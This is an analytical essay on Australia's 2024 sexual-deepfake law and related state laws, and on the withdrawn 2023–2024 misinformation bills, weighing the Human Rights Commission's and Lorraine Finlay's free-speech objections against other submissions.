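The Commission said that women make up 99% of the people targeted in deepfake pornography. The figure comes from *2023 State of Deepfakes*, a report by the US consumer security website Home Security Heroes. The report counted 95,820 deepfake videos across more than 100 websites and 85 dedicated channels. It found that 98% were pornographic and that 94% of the people in those videos worked in entertainment.

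The 99% figure mostly covers famous women on public websites. It does not cover still images, private group chats or the "nudify" apps that remove clothes from an ordinary photo. The Commission was right that women are the main targets, but this figure is poor evidence about the "everyday people" the Commission said were increasingly affected.

The committee took another common claim, that 90–95% of deepfakes are non-consensual pornography, from a submission by Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, not from the Commission's. Delfino credited the detection company Sensity AI, which had tracked deepfake videos online since late 2018. In 2019 the company, then called Deeptrace, reported finding 14,678 deepfake videos and classed 96% as non-consensual pornography. These counts are old and depend heavily on where a company looks, because a search that includes many pornography sites will find a lot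 of pornography. When Resemble AI counted reported incidents in 2025 instead of videos, about a quarter were political.

The committee's report quotes the eSafety Commissioner as saying that explicit deepfakes had increased by as much as 550% "year on year since 2019", but that rate is almost certainly wrong. Home Security Heroes reported a total rise of 550% from 2019 to 2023, which fits the two counts above. A 550% rise every year would have turned 14,678 videos into about 26 million by 2023.

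The evidence of harm to individuals is more convincing. Delfino told the committee that some victims had panic attacks or were afraid to leave home. Noelle Martin, a campaigner who has been a target herself, called the experience "life-destroying and shattering". The Commission based its legal argument on such harms, saying that sexual deepfakes violate the right to privacy, threaten security of person through psychological and physical harm, and can interfere with the right to work by damaging careers.

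A well-known Australian case involved a much milder image. In January 2024, Nine News broadcast a photo of Georgie Purcell, a Victorian state MP, altered to enlarge her breasts and expose her midriff. Nine apologised and blamed automation in Photoshop. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, replied that the changes would have required human intervention and approval. Much of the coverage was about whether AI was to blame, but that would not matter under the bill, which treats hand-edited and AI-generated material alike. However, a picture of a clothed woman was probably not sexual enough to count. The case shows how a newsroom can sexualise a politician without intending to make pornography, a problem criminal law is badly suited to fix.

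### Does consent answer the free-speech question?

The submission does not apply the Article 19 test, although a ban on sharing images limits expression. Parliament's human rights committee examined the bill and made no comment.

Whether criminalisation is justified depends mostly on consent. An adult performer who agrees to publication is not a victim. Someone who sends a realistic sexual fake of a colleague against her will has a very weak claim to be contributing to public debate. The law protects her privacy and reputation, which Article 19 recognises as legitimate aims.

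Satire is a harder case. Suppose a cartoonist draws the federal treasurer naked to mock an empty budget and posts the drawing. It shows a real adult's sexual organs, and the cartoonist knows he has not consented. The Law Society of NSW's *Review of the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024* (2024) warned that the offence might cover obvious fakes such as cartoons. The cartoonist's defence would be that a reasonable person would find the drawing acceptable. She would very likely win, but she would have to rely on "any other relevant matters" because the listed factors do not mention politics, art or journalism.

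The Law Council of Australia, the national lawyers' body, supported new offences in principle but had objections to the bill, which it summarises in *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024* (2024). It thought the bill could cover a wide range of innocent conduct, and that community standards should be part of the offence itself, so that prosecutors would have to prove from the start that the conduct was unacceptable. It also thought the penalties might be disproportionate, because similar state offences generally carried a maximum of three years.

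Another Senate committee, which checks bills for their effect on personal rights, noted that the bill did not define "sexual pose" and might cover non-sexual nudity. The Commission welcomed the open wording because it would let courts consider a person's cultural and religious background. For example, a photo without a headscarf can be deeply humiliating for some women but ordinary for others. But Article 19 also requires a law to be clear, and Finlay had told senators two months earlier that disinformation laws needed precise definitions. Open wording is easier to defend in this bill because nobody has to decide whether a political claim is true.

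The Law Society also feared that heavy penalties would encourage platforms to remove satire and dissent. It cited a discussion of Britain's Online Safety Bill, which imposed duties on platforms. The Australian bill mainly targeted individual senders, so the argument applies less strongly to it.

Clough proposed stating clearly that the material must be realistic. This would protect the cartoonist without weakening the law against convincing fakes, and seems the best of the suggested changes. A news photo of naked prisoners would still depend on the exception, because the bill also covers real images.

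### Child offenders

The bill protected adults, and existing offences already covered sexual images of children. But children could still be prosecuted under the new law, because the federal age of criminal responsibility is 10. For example, a 13-year-old who shared a sexual deepfake of a teacher could face prosecution. For children under 14, prosecutors must also prove that the child knew the conduct was seriously wrong.

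The Commission asked the committee to consider this carefully and noted that Hollonds had raised it. It also quoted the Attorney-General's answer that police would use discretion and that "by and large children are not gaoled in Australia". The Commission did not propose a safeguard, but the Law Council suggested requiring the federal Director of Public Prosecutions to approve any case against a child under 16. Victoria and NSW already had a similar rule, which would have been easy to copy.

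### What became law

The committee supported the bill in August 2024, and Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* (2024) took effect on 3 September. The Act keeps the threshold of three penalty orders and has no standalone offence for creating the material and no special approval rule for children. The committee recommended only that the Attorney-General review the threshold after two years. It referred the creation offence to the federal, state and territory attorneys-general, asking them to continue work on matching laws across the country. The Commission had more success with education. The committee urged the government to run a public campaign and improve teaching in schools, though the Act includes neither.

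The first person prosecuted under the Act was William Yeates, a 20-year-old from Adelaide. The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) reports that he used AI to turn photos of a teenager, including one from her Year 12 graduation, into degrading sexual images and videos, which he posted online. He pleaded guilty to two counts of the aggravated creation offence, as well as harassment and publishing personal data. In October 2026 the judge gave him a suspended sentence of two years and three months, citing his youth, mental health, guilty plea and good prospects of rehabilitation. The victim still needs psychological support and fears that the images will reappear. The high maximum penalty did not prevent a lenient sentence here, though one case is little evidence of how courts sentence in general.

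If Yeates had kept the images on his laptop, the federal Act would not have applied. NSW has since closed this gap in state law. Everingham explains in *NSW criminalises sexually explicit deepfakes* that the state's parliament passed a law in September 2025 making it a crime to produce a sexually explicit deepfake of a real person. The NSW Department of Communities and Justice says the law applies to conduct from 16 February 2026. A court can fine an offender as much as $11,000, impose a prison term of no more than three years, or do both. The start date addresses the Commission's concern about retrospective punishment, but it can still be difficult to prove when someone made a file.

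Queensland was considering its own changes in October 2026. According to Cedar News' *New Queensland laws ironing out a legal loophole on pornographic 'deepfakes'* (2026), the proposed maximum was three years in prison for adults and 18 months for children.

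## Why Finlay opposed the misinformation bills

Finlay thought the misinformation bills would lead platforms to remove legitimate opinions. The bills left social media companies and other platforms to decide first whether a statement was false or misleading. That is harder to decide than whether the person shown in a sexual deepfake consented, which is the question for a court applying the sexual deepfake law.

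### How the 2023 draft would have worked

Eight technology companies, including Google, Meta and TikTok, had signed a voluntary code on misinformation that began in February 2021. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, found many flaws in the code and asked for legal powers to back it up. According to Fraser and Murphy's (2024) Parliamentary Library guide, *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024*, the Coalition government welcomed this advice in 2022 and promised a law. Labor won office that year and in June 2023 published its own draft, the *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2023* (Department of Infrastructure, 2023).

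Under the draft, ACMA could require platforms to keep records and hand over information. If voluntary efforts fell short, it could ask the industry to write a new code, which would become compulsory for every company in that part of the industry once ACMA registered it. If the industry wrote no code, if a code failed, or in an emergency, ACMA could write a standard itself. The Department of Infrastructure's *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2023 Guidance Note* (2023) gives the maximum fines for companies as the greater of $2.75 million or 2% of global turnover for breaking a code, and the greater of $6.88 million or 5% for breaking a standard. These fines applied to platforms, not to the people who posted on them.

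A post was misinformation if it contained information that was "false, misleading or deceptive", was available to at least one user in Australia, was "reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm", and was not covered by an exclusion. It was disinformation if the person spreading it also intended to deceive. Deepfakes fell under the same definitions as other content. Harm included hatred against a group, disruption of public order, damage to democratic processes, and harm to health, the environment or the economy. The exclusions covered good-faith satire and entertainment, professional news, material from accredited educational institutions, and anything authorised by a federal, state, territory or local government.

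### The four objections

The Commission finished its submission on 18 August 2023. Six days later, Finlay's (2023) article in *The Australian*, *Why Misinformation Bill risks Freedoms it Aims to Protect*, set out the Commission's four main concerns. The view she expressed on this bill under her own name was the same as the Commission's.

Finlay thought the definitions were so broad that someone could label an unpopular opinion misinformation and censor it. The Australian Human Rights Commission noted that the draft did not say whether "information" meant only facts or also opinion, commentary and creative work. The draft also did not explain how to treat a statement that was true when posted but later became false, as often happens with health advice in a pandemic. The voluntary code had a narrower definition, which covered only content that was "verifiably" false, misleading or deceptive.

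She also thought the harm threshold was extremely low. The draft required serious harm but never defined "serious". The harm only had to be reasonably likely, and a post only had to contribute to it, however slightly. Finlay went too far when she wrote that the definitions gave no guidance on how to judge harm. The draft listed nine matters to consider, including how far and fast the post might spread and how severe its effects might be, but it set no minimum. The government's explanation that serious harm must be "severe and wide-reaching" appeared only in the guidance note.

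Her objection to the exemption for government content is the easiest to accept. Governments can spread misinformation, and people are more likely to believe it because it is official. The exemption gave no equivalent protection to the opposition, minor parties or independents. The Commission thought some other exclusions were too narrow. For example, they did not seem to cover United Nations bodies, and it was unclear whether they covered an academic who criticised her own university. These problems arose because the draft exempted content based on who produced it instead of what was in it.

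Finlay also saw "inherent dangers" in letting any one body, whether a government department or a platform, decide what to censor. The Commission had warned earlier in 2023 against any such body becoming "the sole arbiter of 'truth'". The government replied in its guidance note that ACMA would supervise platforms' systems and have no role in deciding what was truthful.

The Commission did not think ACMA could judge a system without judging content. If a code required platforms to act quickly on misinformation, ACMA could find a breach only by deciding that particular posts were misinformation and that the platform should have acted on them. This argument is convincing for any duty that depends on results, such as the draft's requirement that codes give the community "adequate protection". It is weaker for duties such as publishing complaint figures or showing who paid for a political advertisement,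 because ACMA could check those without deciding whether anything was true.

The phrase "sole arbiter" is a slight exaggeration, since many platforms would have made the first decision separately. But the fines would have given them all the same incentive. Fraser and Murphy quote the Law Council of Australia reporting concerns that platforms would remove too much to avoid penalties.

### Three invented posts

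The week before a federal election, a fabricated video shows an electoral official announcing that voting has moved from Saturday to Sunday. In a non-election year, the federal opposition posts that a new fuel levy will cost 50,000 jobs, a figure that economists dispute. A state government that also opposes the levy repeats the figure in an official advertisement.

| Post | False, misleading or deceptive? | Likely to contribute to serious harm? | Excluded? | Misinformation under the 2023 draft? |
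| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video with the wrong polling date | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opposition's jobs claim | Disputed | Disputed | No | Unclear |
| State government's advertisement | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | No |

The definition fits the video well, because anyone can check the date and people who turn up on Sunday lose their vote. It is less clear what a platform could have to do about it. Codes and standards could cover electoral content only if it was disinformation, so they might not apply when a voter believed the video and shared it. That limit matters only if a false date counts as electoral content, which is uncertain because it stops people voting rather than influencing how they vote.

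The jobs claim is a forecast, so nobody can show it is false in the same way. One reviewer might call it misleading because it ignores the jobs the levy would pay for, and might add that the claim harms the economy by discouraging investment. Another could reject both points. ACMA seems unlikely to fine a company over such a post, but a cautious platform might still restrict it.

If the opposition party had run its claim as a properly authorised election advertisement, no code or standard could have covered it, a protection that Finlay's article does not mention. But the protection applied only to material meant mainly to influence votes, which under the draft did not include messages meant mainly to encourage debate about policy.

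The state government's advertisement could never count as misinformation, even with the same words and the same weak evidence. The exemption covered every level of government, so it would always have favoured people in office over their opponents, even when those in office were not from the party in power in Canberra.

### Automated filters

Platforms handle far too many posts for people to assess each one in this way. In a 2024 article for The Conversation, republished by Open Forum as *Combating misinformation*, Finlay and the lawyer Žemyna Kuliukas described how large technology companies already use AI to detect misinformation. These filters look for misleading styles of writing, compare claims with outside evidence and check details such as the sharer's profile. Finlay and Kuliukas argued that the filters are hard to adapt to one country's legal definitions and hard to hold to account.

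The two jobs claims have identical wording, so a filter would need to know who had authorised each one to tell them apart. It would also have to estimate whether a post might contribute to serious harm in Australia, which lawyers could dispute. Newer filters built on language models can take a written definition as an instruction, so adapting them is probably easier than it was in 2024, but that does not make a vague definition clearer. A user whose post is removed may also never learn which part of the definition it supposedly met.

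Finlay and Kuliukas also warned that the draft could cover people who "add one inadvertent teaspoon to an ocean of harm". For example, someone might leave out an important detail just to fit a platform's character limit. They did not propose a minimum contribution that would solve this.

### What the 2024 bill changed

After 2,418 submissions and about 20,000 comments, the government introduced a revised bill on 12 September 2024. Information now had to be "reasonably verifiable" as false, misleading or deceptive. The bill also defined serious harm. It had to have significant and far-reaching consequences for the community or severe consequences for an individual, and fall into one of six categories:

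- interference with elections or referendums
- harm to public health
- vilification
- intentional physical injury
- imminent damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of emergency services
- imminent harm to the economy.

The government removed the exemption for government content, thereby accepting one of Finlay's main objections. According to Fraser and Murphy, the new exclusions covered satire, professional news, and reasonable academic, artistic, scientific or religious uses. The government also dropped the special limits on electoral content, so opposition parties were treated the same as the government but lost the protection for their authorised advertisements.

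The new wording would probably have protected the opposition's jobs claim, because a disputed forecast is hard to verify as false and any harm to the economy would not be imminent. Fraser and Murphy also thought the bill implied that a code could require platforms to remove disinformation involving "inauthentic behaviour", such as the use of bot networks, but not ordinary misinformation. They still saw problems, because the bill did not define vilification, experts had disagreed about public health during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the minister could add new matters to consider when assessing harm.

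In *Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation Bill 2024* (2024), the summary of its October submission, the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed the bill's clearer definitions but advised Parliament not to pass it in its current form. The bill still contained the phrase "reasonably likely to cause or contribute to", and the Commission considered this threshold too low.

The Commission also wanted Parliament to remove the category of economic harm, because it could lead to censorship of people who criticised a company's environmental or human rights record. Finlay and Kuliukas had made this point earlier in almost the same words, which suggests that her arguments shaped the submission. But the revised category was narrower than the one they had criticised. The government's example was false information that could start a run on a bank, which is much easier to connect to public order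 than ordinary criticism of a company.

Two of the Commission's other requests would have made the law easier to monitor. The 2024 bill had dropped reporting on how common false, misleading or deceptive content was, and the Commission wanted platforms to report it. Someone would still have to decide which posts were false, but errors in these figures would not silence anyone. The bill also provided for a review of its effect on free expression after three years, and the Commission asked for an extra review after twelve months because technology changes so quickly.

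The Commission's position on news is harder to reconcile with its concern for free speech. Nakano, Kalenberg and Flude (2025), in *How Do We Tackle Disinformation Online?*, report that the Commission opposed the exemption for professional news because news organisations can spread misinformation too. This is consistent with its dislike of exemptions based on who is speaking, but removing the exemption would have exposed more speech to definitions that the Commission considered too vague.

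### The withdrawal and the bill's supporters

The government withdrew the bill on 24 November 2024. Parliament of Australia's *Chair's Foreword* records that the chair of the Senate committee examining the bill received a letter about the withdrawal from the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, on 22 November. The government had no majority in the Senate and saw "no pathway" to passing the bill there. The Daily Aus' *Federal Government decides to abandon misinformation bill* explains that the Coalition opposed it and the Greens wanted it withdrawn.

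The Coalition and the Greens opposed the bill for different reasons. David Coleman, the Coalition's communications spokesman, said platforms would censor content to avoid large fines. He had quoted Finlay's criticisms at length in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Human Rights Commissioner slams Labor's misinformation bill* (2023), released the day her article appeared. Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens called misinformation a growing danger to democracy but doubted that the bill would achieve enough. Finlay's free-speech argument helped the opposition make its case but does not explain the Greens' position, so the bill's failure was only partly a victory for her argument.

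Rowland defended the bill in her withdrawal statement for the Australian Government, *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024*. She said that the bill dealt with seriously harmful content while strongly protecting free speech, and that 80% of Australians wanted action. It would have made platforms publish risk assessments and given users a way to challenge moderation decisions. The right to challenge decisions partly answers Finlay's objection, because it can get wrongly removed posts restored, but it helps less when a post is restored after the debate has moved on.

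The Human Rights Law Centre, an advocacy organisation, used the same treaty as the Commission but reached a different conclusion. In *Submission on the Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024*, Mejia-Canales (2024) argued that false information can itself threaten people's rights. Social media users had accused an innocent person of a mass stabbing in Sydney, for instance, and a Queensland doctor had withdrawn from the COVID-19 vaccine rollout after false claims about deaths at his clinic led to threats against him. In an opinion piece, *Major flaw in new disinformation law*, Mejia-Canales called action against harmful disinformation "entirely consistent with freedom of expression". He thought the bill's main weakness was that it trusted platforms to regulate themselves, and he wanted the law to impose a duty of care on them.

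Mejia-Canales acknowledged the risk to free speech, warning in his submission that excessive regulation could stifle debate. Like the Commission, he asked for clearer definitions and an earlier first review. They disagreed mainly about whether Parliament should strengthen the imperfect bill, as the Centre wanted, or reject it as it stood, as the Commission wanted. The Centre's examples make a good case for having some law, but they do not show that the bill's definitions were precise enough.

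Daniel Angus, a professor at QUT's Digital Media Research Centre, thought the bill did too little. In September 2024 he welcomed its coverage of elections and its protections for satire and academic work, but criticised it for exempting mainstream media and leaving out climate misinformation. He also objected that it did not guarantee researchers access to the data that platforms gave ACMA. By November, Rowland was listing a data access scheme for researchers among the bill's features, which seems to at least partly meet that objection.

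Angus and the Commission both disliked the exemption for news, but they disagreed about whether the legislation should cover environmental harm. The Commission had criticised the 2023 draft for including it, because it said this was a subject on which reasonable people could differ. Angus regretted that the 2024 bill did not cover climate misinformation.

Nakano and colleagues suggest a way to challenge falsehoods without removing them. They describe EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that publishes corrections and keeps a database of more than 18,000 examples of pro-Kremlin disinformation. Critics say the project does not clearly explain how it chooses cases. A similar Australian body would still have to judge what was true, but people could read its reasoning alongside the original claim and decide for themselves.

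### The 2025 submissions and Finlay's later position

The Australian Human Rights Commission returned to the withdrawn bill in July 2025, in a submission to a UN advisory committee. The submission, *Impact of Disinformation on the Enjoyment and Realisation of Human Rights* (2025), says the bill had failed to protect free expression adequately and could have privileged "government narratives" over dissent. The second criticism fits the 2023 draft much better than the 2024 bill, which had no exemption for government content. But the 2024 bill might still have favoured government views indirectly. A platform trying to verify a claim about vaccines, for example, would probably have relied on official health advice, even if that advice later turned out to be wrong.

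In September 2025 the Australian Human Rights Commission made a submission to a Senate inquiry into false information about climate change and energy. In that submission, *Information Integrity on Climate Change and Energy* (2025), the Commission recommended independent research, a response based on human rights law, more transparency from platforms, more money for digital literacy, and an AI Act. It wanted platforms to share data on how common misinformation is, as it had in 2024.

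Finlay (2025) wrote *Tackling misinformation must not silence debate* in *The Australian* on 29 September to clarify the submission. She denied that the Commission wanted to outlaw contested views on climate policy, and said that misinformation could come from climate denial or from "overly alarmist narratives". She also cited Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who had evidence for handwashing in hospitals that other doctors ignored for years. His case is a good reason to protect dissent, but not much of a reason to protect claims that the evidence already disproves.

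Her own example of such a claim was the false one that cloud seeding caused the floods that killed people in Texas in July 2025. It complicated the recovery and led to death threats against a company's staff. If this had happened in Australia, the 2024 bill might well have covered it, because meteorologists could disprove the claim and the bill listed disruption of emergency services as a serious harm. Finlay's objection therefore makes most sense as a concern about what else the bill would cover.

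Finlay accepted that regulation might be part of the response but rejected a "sweeping, catch-all misinformation law". She preferred to consider digital literacy, independent media, more transparent platforms, and action against foreign interference and the use of bots, trolls and deepfakes to manipulate debate. Unlike the Commission's submission, her article does not mention an AI Act, but that does not mean she opposed one.

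Finlay's emphasis changed more than her position between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 she wrote that a response would "realistically" involve "some degree of proscription" of online content. In 2025 she called legislation a "blunt instrument" to use sparingly and gave more space to other measures, though the Commission had already recommended digital literacy in 2023. The 2025 article sounds more reluctant, but in it she was reassuring readers that the Commission did not want another bill like the one she had responded to in 2023. She did not draft a definition she would accept in either article, but in 2025 she said any law would need a clear harm threshold, unambiguous definitions and strong safeguards for free speech, all of which she had found missing from the 2023 draft.
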